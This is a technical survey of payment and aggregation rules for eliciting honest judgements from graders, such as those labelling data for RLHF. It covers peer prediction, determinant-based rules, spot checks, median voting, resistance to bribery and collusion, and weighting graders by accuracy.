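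Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) write in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium of the Bayesian Truth Serum, but that this is guaranteed only as the number of graders per item grows without limit. A later version by Witkowski and Parkes works for small groups. To set a grader's pay, it shifts a second grader's prediction up or down according to the first grader's verdict, then scores the result against a third grader's verdict. But Dasgupta and Ghosh note that graders earn the maximum under this version if they all give the same verdict without assessing the item. Shnayder and colleagues object that asking for predictions is cumbersome and that people reason badly about probabilities.

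### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several items to distinguish informed agreement from lazy agreement. Two graders who approve everything agree just as often when the payer compares their reports on different items. Careful graders agree more often on the same item. The rule pays for a match on a shared item and subtracts the agreement to be expected from the two graders' habits:

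payment = match − [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

The match is 1 if the two graders' reports agree and 0 if they don't. The terms a and b are the shares of "acceptable" reports that the two graders gave on other items, using different items for each grader.

In the running example, careful graders agree on 68% of shared items, and their grades on different items would match 50.7% of the time (0.56² + 0.44²), so they earn 0.68 − 0.507 = 0.173 on average. Two graders who approve everything earn 1 − 1 = 0. Graders who toss coins also earn 0 on average, even if the coins are biased.

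Honesty is an equilibrium because a grader whose partner is honest and careful cannot earn more, on average, by reporting dishonestly. Any way of turning a yes-or-no signal into a report is a mixture of four strategies: reporting it, reversing it, always saying "acceptable" and always saying "unacceptable". With such a partner, the expected pay for these is 0.173, −0.173, 0 and 0. The expected pay for a mixture is a weighted average of these four amounts, so it cannot exceed the 0.173 for honest reporting.

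Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful honesty is also the best-paid equilibrium, even if graders differ in accuracy and change strategy from item to item. Graders who all reverse their reports earn the same amount. If an honest grader who is right more than half the time has any chance, however small, of judging each item, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The payer doesn't need to know who that grader is.

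The incentive to grade carefully weakens as one verdict becomes more common. If careful graders are right with probability r and a share π of the answers is acceptable, grading carefully raises a grader's expected score by 2(2r − 1)²π(1 − π). If care costs a grader 2 cents per answer and careful graders are right 80% of the time, the payer must multiply the scores by about 12 cents to cover that cost when 60% of answers are acceptable, 31 cents when 90% are, and $2.81 when 99% are.

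This rule handles only two verdicts, and the obvious extension to more can reward graders for blurring distinctions. For example, suppose that two honest graders give these grades to 100 answers:

| First grader | Second: poor | Second: good | Second: excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Good | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Excellent | 2 | 15 | 18 |

When the two graders report honestly, they give the same grade to 58% of the answers. Their grades for different answers would match 33.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.245. If they both write "good" whenever they mean "excellent", they match on 88% of the answers and would match 58% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.30.

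Shnayder and colleagues avoid this with a rule called correlated agreement. For each pair of grades i and j, the payer needs to know whether

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

is positive, which means that the pair occurs more often on the same item than on different items. The payer counts every such pair as a match. In the example, "good" with "excellent" is such a pair, so honest graders earn 0.30 and gain nothing by merging the grades.

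Honesty always earns the sum of the positive values of Δ. Any other strategy can only leave out some of these values or include negative ones, so none can earn more. Shnayder and colleagues call this result informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and that reporting without looking at the output pays strictly less. Some dishonest strategies may pay as much as honesty, but *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that honesty is strictly best if no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative values. In the example, "good" and "excellent" have the same pattern, so a grader has no financial reason to distinguish them.

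Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform did not meet the condition under which the simple extension works. A payer who does not know the signs can estimate them from graders' reports on many items, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

### The determinant rule

Kong's rule does not need the signs, and it makes honesty a dominant strategy as well as the best-paid one. For yes-or-no reports, two graders judge at least four items. The payer divides the items into two sets and tabulates how often each pair of reports occurred in each set. The payer calculates each table's determinant, which is the number of joint approvals times the number of joint rejections, minus the product of the two disagreement counts. The payment is the product of the two determinants.

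For careful graders in the running example, the determinant of the underlying probabilities is

0.40 × 0.28 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0864.

The determinant is 0 if either grader approves everything. Since the rule multiplies two independent estimates of the determinant, the expected payment is proportional to its square, about 0.0075. Graders with opposite tastes therefore still earn a positive amount on average, because the square of a negative determinant is positive.

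The proof uses the fact that the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. A grader's strategy is a matrix giving the probability of each report after each signal, and this matrix multiplies the table of signals. Its determinant lies between −1 and 1, and reaches those limits only if the grader is honest or consistently swaps the labels. All other strategies shrink the payment, whatever the other grader does. A grader who reads three-quarters of the answers and approves the rest has a strategy with a determinant of 0.75, and so earns 0.75², or 56%, of the honest payment.

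Earlier rules with similar guarantees paid for mutual information, a measure of how much one grader's reports reveal about another's. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that nobody can estimate the usual version without bias from a fixed number of items, because it is not a polynomial in the probabilities. The determinant is a polynomial, so a few items are enough for the guarantee.

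Four items are not enough to make pay predictable. Careful graders in the running example get nothing in about 92% of cases, and they sometimes get a negative score. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly this kind of variance falls as graders judge more items.

Kong assumes that items look alike before graders see them, and that each grader uses the same strategy throughout. The main analysis also assumes that graders get their signals without effort. If reading takes effort and the other graders are lazy, the determinant is 0 whatever a grader does, so there is no reason to read. Kong says that no such rule can motivate effort when nobody else is making any. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy only for the choice of what to report. It is still an equilibrium for all graders to be lazy, although they are then paid nothing.

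The payments can also help the payer find the best graders. Kong proves that, with at least three informative graders whose errors are independent given the true quality, differences in the graders' expected pay are proportional to differences in how well their reports track that quality.

### Cheap signals that graders share

These rules pay nothing to graders who ignore the items completely. But graders can also look at an item without judging its quality. Suppose that two graders approve every answer longer than the median and reject the rest, and that length has nothing to do with quality. They agree on every shared item but on only half of different items. In the running example, the rules then give these average scores:

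| Rule | Both careful and honest | Both approve everything | Both report length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Miller and colleagues, quadratic score | 0.784 | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.173 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kong, determinant before squaring | 0.0864 | 0 | 0.25 |

Reporting length earns almost three times as much as honesty under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and more than eight times as much under Kong's once the determinants are squared. It is also an equilibrium, because a grader who reads carefully while the partner reports length earns 0 under both rules. The graders do not need to agree perfectly on the low-effort signal. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an evenly split signal on which they agree only 68% of the time pays slightly more than careful honesty.

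Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. For any rule that bases pay only on graders' reports and works without advance knowledge of how their signals are distributed, there are situations in which graders prefer another equilibrium to the honest one. Such a rule cannot distinguish careful judgements from a low-effort signal with exactly the same statistical pattern, so it must pay the same for both. Because judging carefully takes more effort, all the graders prefer the equilibrium in which they report the low-effort signal.

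This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because they assume that each grader has only one signal per item. Dasgupta and Ghosh treat a grader who makes no effort as tossing a coin. Kong's proof requires that a grader's report depend on the item only through the signal the payer wants, so that nothing else links it to the other graders' reports. Shared knowledge of an answer's length violates that requirement. It also means that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, since a grader does better by reporting length when the other graders report it.

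The argument does not show that graders will coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe, and honesty remains an equilibrium if they don't. Length is an obvious candidate, though, because many graders already favour long answers. A payer who knew that careful graders agree on 68% of items could also be suspicious of perfect agreement. Kong mentions another approach, developed with Schoenebeck, which assumes that more sophisticated graders know what less sophisticated ones believe.

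If honest graders all overrate long answers, their shared error increases their agreement and so their pay. A grader who learns to correct for length may then agree less with the others and earn less.

### Why spot checks can work better

A payer can discourage graders from relying on signals that take little effort to observe by having a trusted evaluator grade some of the items. Gao and colleagues compare two ways to use these checks. The payer can add them to a peer prediction rule, which still sets the pay for unchecked items, or can pay a fixed amount for unchecked items and ignore the other graders' reports. Gao and colleagues prove that the peer comparisons do not reduce the number of checks needed for any of the rules they examined that work without knowledge of the signals' distribution.

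To see why, suppose in the running example that careful grading costs 2 cents per item and a score of 1 is worth $1. On checked items, the payer scores the grader using Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, with a trusted evaluator who is always right as the partner. Careful grading then earns 28.8 cents per checked item, and reporting length earns nothing. If unchecked items bring a fixed payment, careful grading is worthwhile when the payer checks at least 7% of items, whatever the other graders do.

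Suppose the payer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for unchecked items. Graders who coordinate on length then earn 50 cents per unchecked item, while honest graders earn 17.3 cents. The payer has to check about 56% of items before every grader earns at least as much from honesty as from coordinating on length. Smaller peer payments would lower this figure, but it would fall to 7% only if they were zero. The fixed payment needs fewer checks because the checks only have to make honesty worthwhile for one grader at a time, whereas under the peer rule they also have to outweigh the reward for coordinating.

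Gao and colleagues count only the cost of the checks. They assume the rewards cost the payer nothing, as with course grades or points on a website. They also assume that the trusted evaluator's judgement is closer to the careful signal than to the low-effort one.

### Graders who differ in kind

Comparing graders with their peers works less well when they disagree because their standards differ. *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2015) gives a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium for graders who hold different private beliefs but are otherwise alike. It also proves that no rule can make honesty strictly best for graders who differ in kind as well as in their beliefs.

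A strict grader may find an answer unacceptable but believe that 70% of the other graders will approve it. A grader with ordinary standards may find the same answer acceptable and also believe that 70% will approve it. If pay depends only on the graders' reports, these two graders expect the same payment as each other for saying "acceptable", and likewise for saying "unacceptable". The payment rule therefore cannot make honest reporting strictly better for both of them.

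Comparing reports over many items helps, because a strict grader's record differs from an ordinary grader's, but it does not remove the problem completely. If one grader likes exactly the answers that another dislikes, the first grader's honest reports look the same as the second's reversed reports. Kong's rule permits such differences only because it pays the same for honest reports as for reports with the labels consistently swapped. Radanovic and Faltings likewise settle for a rule that encourages consistent reporting and makes honesty a weak equilibrium, in which a grader loses nothing by being honest but may gain nothing.

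### Bonuses with a cut-off

Under the rules so far, honesty maximises a grader's average score, but this guarantees the highest average pay only if pay rises in proportion to the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that payers often prefer to give a bonus to graders who pass a threshold, in which case honesty may no longer be an equilibrium.

One example is the peer truth serum, which pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the report is. In the running example, a match on "acceptable" earns 1/0.56, or 1.79, and a match on "unacceptable" earns 1/0.44, or 2.27. When paired with a careful partner, an honest grader earns an average of 1.35 per item, and a grader who always says "unacceptable" earns an average of 1. But if the payer gives a bonus only for items that earn the top score of 2.27, the honest grader gets it on 28% of items and the grader who always says "unacceptable"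 gets it on 44%.

The payer can correct this the same way as for cautious graders, by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The lottery adds randomness, which makes it harder to tell good graders from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each recovers some of the lost precision.

They also propose a rule for yes-or-no reports called enforced agreement. The payer decides in advance how many reports of each kind a grader should have, flips randomly chosen reports to remove any surplus, and then pays for plain agreement. A grader who approves everything therefore has some reports changed at random. In their simulations, this rule was usually the most sensitive to effort among the rules that keep honesty optimal for any payment that increases with the score.

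### Jurors paid for siding with the majority

Paying for plain agreement remains attractive because it is simple, and some online dispute systems pay jurors according to whether they voted with the majority. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, study what such jurors would do if they cared only about pay and effort. In their model, effort makes "well-informed" jurors more accurate and "misinformed" jurors less accurate, and no juror knows which kind they are. Without effort, every juror is right half the time. Jurors can vote against their own signal if past cases suggest this pays better.

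Let Q be the extra pay, measured in units of effort, that a well-informed juror expects from voting for the correct verdict instead of the wrong one. With Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's example effort function, a juror makes no effort unless Q is greater than 2. Above that, the juror is right with probability 1 − 1/Q, so being right 80% of the time requires a Q of 5.

When payment depends only on how many jurors voted the same way, making no effort is always an equilibrium, because if everyone else is tossing a coin, neither verdict is more likely to win. Under any such payment, every equilibrium that tends to produce the correct verdict also has a counterpart in which each juror makes the same effort but votes the opposite way, so payments that can support a jury that is right 95% of the time can also support one that is wrong 95% of the time.

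Payments can remove some of the other bad equilibria. If a juror's pay never falls as more jurors vote the same way, there is no equilibrium in which some jurors lean towards one verdict and others towards the opposite one. The same is true if the majority shares a reward and the minority shares a loss at least as large. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach then use linear programming to find the cheapest payments that support a chosen share of correct votes without jurors losing money on average. These payments make the desired equilibrium possible, but the coin-tossing and mirror-image equilibria still exist.

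The equilibrium the jurors reach depends on how they start. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated 100 jurors who began by making some effort and voting honestly. Over 50 rounds, the jurors adjusted their behaviour to the previous round's votes. With a fixed reward for siding with the majority, verdicts were mostly random when the reward was worth 2.5 units of effort or less. With larger rewards, juries became almost always right if enough jurors were well-informed, and almost always wrong if too few were. When the jurors made little effort at the start, the verdicts stayed mostly random.

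The cheapest payments did not always work either. When Caragiannis and Schwartzbach aimed for 75% correct votes and the jury was about evenly divided between well-informed and misinformed members, effort fell towards zero and the verdicts became random. This happened because the payments hardly changed when the vote was close, so jurors had little to gain from making an effort in those cases. Payments that treated the target as a minimum instead of an exact figure worked much better, and juries then reached good verdicts for every target, provided that more than 75% of the jurors were well-informed.

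## Theory of graders who gain from the verdict itself

The payment rules in the last two sections assume that graders care only about their pay and the effort of grading. Some graders also have a stake in the verdict. The maker of an output may bribe a grader to approve it, or a grader may want a model trained to their own taste or own part of a competing system. The payer can try to offer enough pay for accuracy to outweigh these interests, or can combine the reports in a way that leaves each grader little to gain from lying.

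### Exaggeration under an average and a median

Suppose five graders score an answer from 0 to 10, and their signals are 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The table shows how one dishonest grader could change the verdict.

| What happens | Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five graders are honest | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5.6 | 6 |
| A grader who wants a verdict of 7 reports 10 | 4, 5, 6, 6, 10 | 6.2 | 6 |
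| A grader bribed by the maker reports 10 instead of 4 | 5, 6, 6, 7, 10 | 6.8 | 6 |
| A grader who owns a rival system reports 0 instead of 7 | 0, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 4.2 | 5 |

With five graders, one grader's lie moves the average by a fifth of the lie's size but moves the median no further than a neighbouring score, however large the lie.

*Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) explains why exaggeration does not help a grader when the verdict is the median score. If a grader's ideal verdict is above the median, reporting a score higher than that ideal leaves the median where it is, and reporting a lower one either leaves it there or moves it further away. With an even number of graders, the payer must use the lower or the upper of the two middle scores, because averaging them would make exaggeration worthwhile again.

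This argument assumes each grader wants the verdict close to their own signal. A bribed grader wants a 10 whatever the quality of the answer, so their best move is to report 10 under either rule. The median therefore limits the damage from a bribe but doesn't make the bribed grader honest. If the graders only approve or reject, the median is a majority vote, and a bribed grader who approves everything does as much harm as the lazy grader in the running example.

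The median also loses some accuracy when everyone is honest. If graders' errors follow a bell curve, the median's mean squared error is about π/2 times the average's, so the payer needs about 57% more graders for the same precision. The loss can be much larger when opinion is lopsided. If three graders report 0 and two report 10, the average is 4 but the median is 0, and hiring more graders with the same split of opinion would not close the gap.

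Caragiannis and colleagues show how to reduce this loss using Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem. Moulin proved that if a rule treats all graders alike, keeps the verdict between the lowest and highest scores, and gives no grader a reason to misreport their ideal verdict, then it takes the median of the n graders' scores and n − 1 "phantom" scores that the payer fixes in advance. With phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the verdict in the lopsided example is 4, the same as the average. On a scale from 0 to 1 with many graders, the ordinary median has a worst-case mean squared error of 1/4, and the best choice of phantoms lowers it to 1/16.

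### Outbidding an outside interest

In an earlier example, a grader gained $1 for each approved output that worked and lost $1 for each that failed. A grader who approved an output after an "unacceptable" signal lost 45 cents on average. If the maker secretly adds 50 cents for every approval, the grader gains an average of 5 cents by approving such outputs, and so approves everything. The payer can restore honesty by raising the gain and loss to $1.20, because the grader then loses about 55 cents on average by approving such an output, which is more than the maker's 50 cents.

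However, this works only because the grader is fairly sure that the output is bad. A grader who gives an output a 48% chance of working expects to lose only about 5 cents by approving it, and will take the bribe. If the gain and loss are each G and the bribe is b, the grader approves every output whose chance of working is above

1/2 − b/(2G).

With a bribe of 50 cents, this threshold rises from 29% when G is $1.20 to 45% when G is $5 and 49% when G is $25, but it never reaches the 50% an honest grader would use.

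A payer who knows the size of the outside interest can cancel its effect. Deducting 50 cents for each approval would bring the threshold back to 50%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* characterises all the payment rules that work this way, and gives bounds for a payer who knows the expert's interest only approximately. But graders who take bribes are unlikely to disclose them.

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes study a payer who does not know the graders' interests. Graders report the probability of an event, and the payer uses their reports to decide how much to spend on something. After seeing whether the event happens, the payer pays each grader according to a proper scoring rule. Graders may also gain or lose in proportion to the spending. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no finite budget can guarantee the decision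 that honest reports would produce, unless the payer ignores the reports.

Small lies cost a grader very little under a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, shifting a report by 10 percentage points costs 100 times as much as shifting it by one, but brings only 10 times the outside gain. A grader with an outside gain can therefore always profit from some small lie.

For example, suppose five graders report the probability that an AI system will prove reliable, and a buyer spends in proportion to their average. One grader owns shares in the system's maker, which gain $1 for each percentage point that the average rises. If a perfect score earns $100, this grader earns the most by overstating the probability by 10 points. Doing so raises the average by 2 points, which is worth $2, and lowers the expected score payment by $1. Raising the perfect score to $1,000 would reduce the overstatement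 to one point, but the buyer might then have to pay the five graders $5,000 in total to guard against an interest worth at most $100.

Adding graders is cheaper. If the buyer splits the original $500 among 50 graders, the shareholder still overstates by 10 points, but the average rises by only 0.2 points. When the decision depends linearly on the average report, Wüthrich and colleagues find that the error is roughly proportional to

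(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the graders' total outside interest, β is the payer's budget, ℓ is how steeply the decision responds to the average, and n is the number of graders. If every new grader brings a similar interest, γ grows in step with n, and adding graders without raising the budget does not help.

Wüthrich and colleagues also propose a payment rule that comes close to the lowest achievable error for decisions of this kind. Under this rule, graders lose the most money by lying in the range where the decision responds most to their reports. No such rule can protect a sharp cut-off, such as accepting a system only if the average is above 70%, because near the cut-off even a tiny lie can change the decision. A payer could soften the cut-off by accepting the system with a probability that rises gradually with the average.

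Bribery is easier to counter than a grader's own stake in the verdict, because the briber must make a profit. In the model, the briber gains in proportion to the payer's spending and promises graders a share of that spending. A small bribe raises the spending slightly, but the briber owes graders their share of all of it, including what the payer would have spent anyway. With a large enough budget for accuracy payments, the payer can make every bribe unprofitable, and all the graders then report honestly.

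Wüthrich and colleagues give the example of a city that will spend $30 million on flood defences, plus up to $100 million more in proportion to the average forecast of extreme weather. A construction company earns 5% of the spending as profit. To rule out bribery, the city needs a budget of $100 million if it consults one expert, $5 million if it consults 20, and $1 million if it consults 100.

This result depends on the form of the bribe. A briber who could pay for a particular report, or only for the increase in spending, would again find some small bribe profitable. The number of graders needed can also be impractically large. Wüthrich and colleagues simulated a lending scheme based on loans of about $80 each to 75 Ugandan farmers, with a briber whose stake equalled the value of the loan. The lender needed around 100,000 graders to profit from using their reports, and each grader's pay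 might then be too small to motivate any effort.

Payers can also try to remove the outside interest instead of outbidding it. The section on human experiments examines this approach through a field experiment on auditors' pay.

### Graders who want a model trained to their taste

In RLHF, graders' verdicts are combined by training a model, and graders may care how that model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers k graders who each compare n pairs of answers. It represents a grader's taste as weights on known features of an answer, such as length or formality. Graders usually choose the answer they value more, and do so more consistently when the difference is large. They can therefore exaggerate a mild preference by always choosing the answer it favours.

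A training method is strategyproof if no grader can expect to get a model they prefer by labelling as if they had different weights, whatever data the other graders supply. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods are not strategyproof. Suppose one grader values only detail and another only friendliness. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no friendliness. If both graders are honest, a developer who maximises their total value chooses A, which is worth 1, over B, which is worth 0.75. But if the first grader pretends to dislike friendliness as much as the second likes it, their weights on friendliness cancel out and the developer chooses B. This raises the first grader's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

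The harm can be much larger than the liar's gain. In a second example, all the graders but one value a feature that only answer A has. The remaining grader values a feature that B has only a little of, and pretends to care intensely about a third feature, which B has plenty of but nobody values. The developer then chooses B, and the graders lose almost all the value they would have got from A. The case is extreme because each honest grader has only a mild preference, and the liar's claim is as strong as all of theirs combined.

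Making a method fully strategyproof also limits how well it can perform. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the worst-case result of any such method is at most 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if a voting rule without chance can select at least three options and nobody can manipulate it, one fixed voter always decides the result.

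Letting one grader decide can give the graders much less total value than another answer would. Suppose that ten graders each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that grader and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to each of them and so almost 10 in total. If one grader decides, the chosen answer is worth only about 1 in total, and the same is true if that grader is picked at random.

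Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each grader's weights from their choices, along with a range of plausible values, and takes the median weight for each feature across the graders. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each possible model using the plausible medians least favourable to that model, then picks the model with the highest score.

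The guarantee assumes that a model can have any combination of feature levels, so it could write longer answers without making them more formal, for example. If the developer knew the graders' weights exactly, the best model would maximise each feature with a positive median weight and minimise each feature with a negative one. A grader who likes long answers could then gain nothing by exaggerating, because only the sign of the median weight would matter.

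In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates leave some room for gaming. The bound on what a grader can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per grader, so it halves when each grader makes four times as many comparisons. The bound also depends on whether the grader's comparisons cover the full range of models the developer might choose.

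The bound on the model's shortfall from the best possible average value has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Going from 10 to 40 graders halves the first part, but each grader must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

Both assumptions behind these guarantees are demanding. Features of real answers are often correlated, as length and detail are. The first part of the bound also assumes that the median taste is close to the average taste when there are many graders, which is reasonable if tastes are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of graders slightly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones, the median favours short answers however many graders take part, even though long answers would give more total value.

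Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two other strategyproof methods. One is to hold a separate vote on each question the model will face. The other is to let a randomly chosen grader decide each question. Because a grader's answer matters only if that grader is chosen, each grader does best to pick their own favourite. A single model can imitate the second method by giving different answers with suitable probabilities.

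They also prove that ordinary RLHF gives equivalent results, and is therefore strategyproof, if graders always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. This is consistent with the examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, in which graders can exaggerate because honest choices are partly random and the developer always gives the answer with the highest total value instead of varying the answers.

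In the worst case, choosing a grader at random achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible value, because a majority's weak preference usually overrides a minority's strong one. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four datasets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared answers from language models.

### Weights based on past accuracy

If a developer eventually learns which answers were better, it can give more influence to graders who have been accurate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse a training process with T rounds. In each round, graders report the probability that one answer is better than another, for a batch of pairs. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of the reports, releases it and observes which answers customers prefer. It then updates each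 grader's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × mean squared error).

The error is the difference between the grader's reported probability and the customers' actual preference, recorded as 1 or 0. A grader who wants the most weight does best to report honestly, because the squared error is the penalty in the quadratic scoring rule.

With 5 graders and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. In the running example, a careful grader has a mean squared error of about 0.156, compared with 0.24 for a lazy grader who always reports 0.6. After 100 rounds, the careful grader has about 2.8 times the lazy grader's weight.

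Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the developer's total squared error minus that of the most accurate grader. Their method's regret grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret per round is ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. Under a plain average or a median, regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case the average per round does not approach zero. They found the same pattern in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

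Surprisingly, they also find that the median encourages dishonesty. This is because each grader in their model wants to submit the report that the developer uses, whereas Caragiannis and colleagues assume that graders want a verdict close to their own view. Graders who want their report to be the median all try to report the same number, whatever they think.

The method's main limitation is that the developer must observe the customers' preference for every pair of answers that the graders compared. (The next section covers ways of weighting honest graders without such outcomes.)

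Another weakness is that the model assumes graders want weight for its own sake. A bribed grader wants weight to influence verdicts, and can build up a good record and then lie about the one output that matters. In a batch of 50 pairs with α at 0.12, the largest possible lie about a single pair reduces the grader's weight by only about 0.24%.

### Charging for influence

A payer can charge interested parties for influencing a verdict instead of trying to stop them. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each party states what every option is worth to them. The auctioneer chooses the option with the highest total value and charges each party for the loss their participation causes the others.

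Suppose answer A is worth $5 to one company, and answer B is worth $3 to another. The auctioneer chooses A and charges the first company $3, which is what the second company loses. If the second company claimed that B was worth $6, it would win, but it would have to pay $5 for an answer worth $3 to it.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. For example, a company that sells baking ingredients and one that sells kitchen equipment might both want to be mentioned when someone asks how to make cookies. In an ordinary VCG auction, the auctioneer would have to find the best of all possible replies. That is not feasible, and using an approximation can give the companies a reason to lie.

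Soumalias and colleagues instead have the auctioneer generate a limited set of replies and ask each company how much it values each one. The auctioneer then picks a reply at random, favouring those with a high total value that the original model would also be likely to give. Their payment rule makes honest reporting each company's best choice, whatever the others report and however few replies the auctioneer generates.

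Charging for influence over the verdict works better for disputes over what people want than for questions of quality. A maker with a large contract at stake would pay for a high score, so the verdict would reflect the contract's value as well as the output's quality. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real applications.

### Graders acting together

A median can resist a minority of graders but not a majority. In the earlier example with five scores, suppose the maker bribes the two graders with signals of 4 and 5. If both report 10, the median rises from 6 to 7. If a grader with a signal of 6 also reports 10, the median rises to 10. Adding phantom scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 would keep the median at 7 even with three bribed graders.

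*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) points out that the median is group strategyproof, meaning that no group can gain by misreporting the verdicts its members want. But this does not protect the payer from three graders who all want a 10, because they get it by reporting the verdict they want.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) uses a median to protect a vote between a candidate's supporters and opponents. It shows that the two sides can't both gain from the same deviation from honesty, so a group of liars would come from only one side. If that side has fewer than half the voters, it can't move the result in its favour.

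Graders can also trade votes when a verdict has several parts. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara decide by majority vote whether a model's answers should be long or short, and whether they should be formal or informal. Ann cares most about long answers but slightly prefers them informal. Ben cares most about formal answers but slightly prefers them short. Cara wants short, informal answers, and gets them if everyone votes honestly. If Ann votes for formal answers in exchange for Ben's vote for long ones, they both get what they care about most. Graders could make the same kind of trade under the median method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, because its guarantee covers only one grader changing their labels while the others keep theirs the same.

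If a randomly chosen grader decides each question, a group's share of the decisions matches its share of the graders. A maker who bribes six of ten graders would control 60% of the questions, instead of winning every majority vote.

Pay for accuracy is much less effective against a group that shares its gains. In the example with a perfect score worth $100, suppose all five graders own the same shares. If they act separately, each overstates the probability by 10 points. If they agree to maximise their combined earnings, each overstates it by up to 50 points, because each now takes into account the gain to all five shareholders. The bribery result from Wüthrich and colleagues holds even when the briber can approach every grader, but it assumes the graders respond separately.

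Under Hao and Duan's method, graders cannot raise one another's weight, because each grader's weight depends only on that grader's own errors. But every grader starts with the same weight, so someone who joins under ten names starts with ten times the influence. A group of graders with good records can also lie together about the same output.

Two colluding companies can defeat a VCG auction without paying anything. Suppose answer A is worth $2 to each of them, and answer B is worth $5 to a third company. With honest reports, B wins by $5 to $4. If the first two companies each claim A is worth $6, A wins by $12 to $5. Neither has to pay, because A would still have won by $6 to $5 if either had stayed away.

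## Methods for combining the graders' reports

An aggregation rule turns the graders' reports into one verdict. The simplest is a majority vote. Other rules give more weight to accurate graders, and some estimate each grader's accuracy from the reports alone. How well any of these rules works depends on how independent the graders' errors are, and a badly chosen payment rule can make those errors correlated.

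### Majority voting and the jury theorem

In the running example, each careful grader is right 80% of the time. With three such graders, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine graders, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

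Graders who never communicate may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people can make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. Suppose 10% of answers are misleading, perhaps because they cite a convincing source that doesn't exist, and each grader is right about 87.5% of ordinary answers but only 12.5% of misleading ones. Each grader is then right 80% of the time overall, but a panel of nine is right only 89.8% of the time, compared with 98% if the graders were fully independent. Adding graders can't raise this above 90%, because a very large panel gets almost every misleading answer wrong.

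Condorcet's theorem also requires equal skill. If one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the payer would do better to use the first grader's judgement alone.

### Weighting graders by their accuracy

Suppose the payer knows that a grader is right with probability p, whether or not the answer is acceptable. The grader is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to approve an acceptable answer as an unacceptable one. This factor is 9 for a grader who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If the graders' errors are independent, the payer can multiply the factors together, or equivalently add their logarithms. Each grader's vote therefore has a weight of

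w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The payer adds the weights of the graders who approve, subtracts the weights of those who reject, and approves the answer if the total is positive. A grader who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

A grader who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined 1.22 of three graders who are right 60% of the time. If the first approves an answer and the other three reject it, the answer has a 73% chance of being acceptable, assuming it was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable beforehand. Outvoting the stronger grader would take six of the weaker ones. If the payer knows that 60% of answers are acceptable, they should also add ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the total for every answer.

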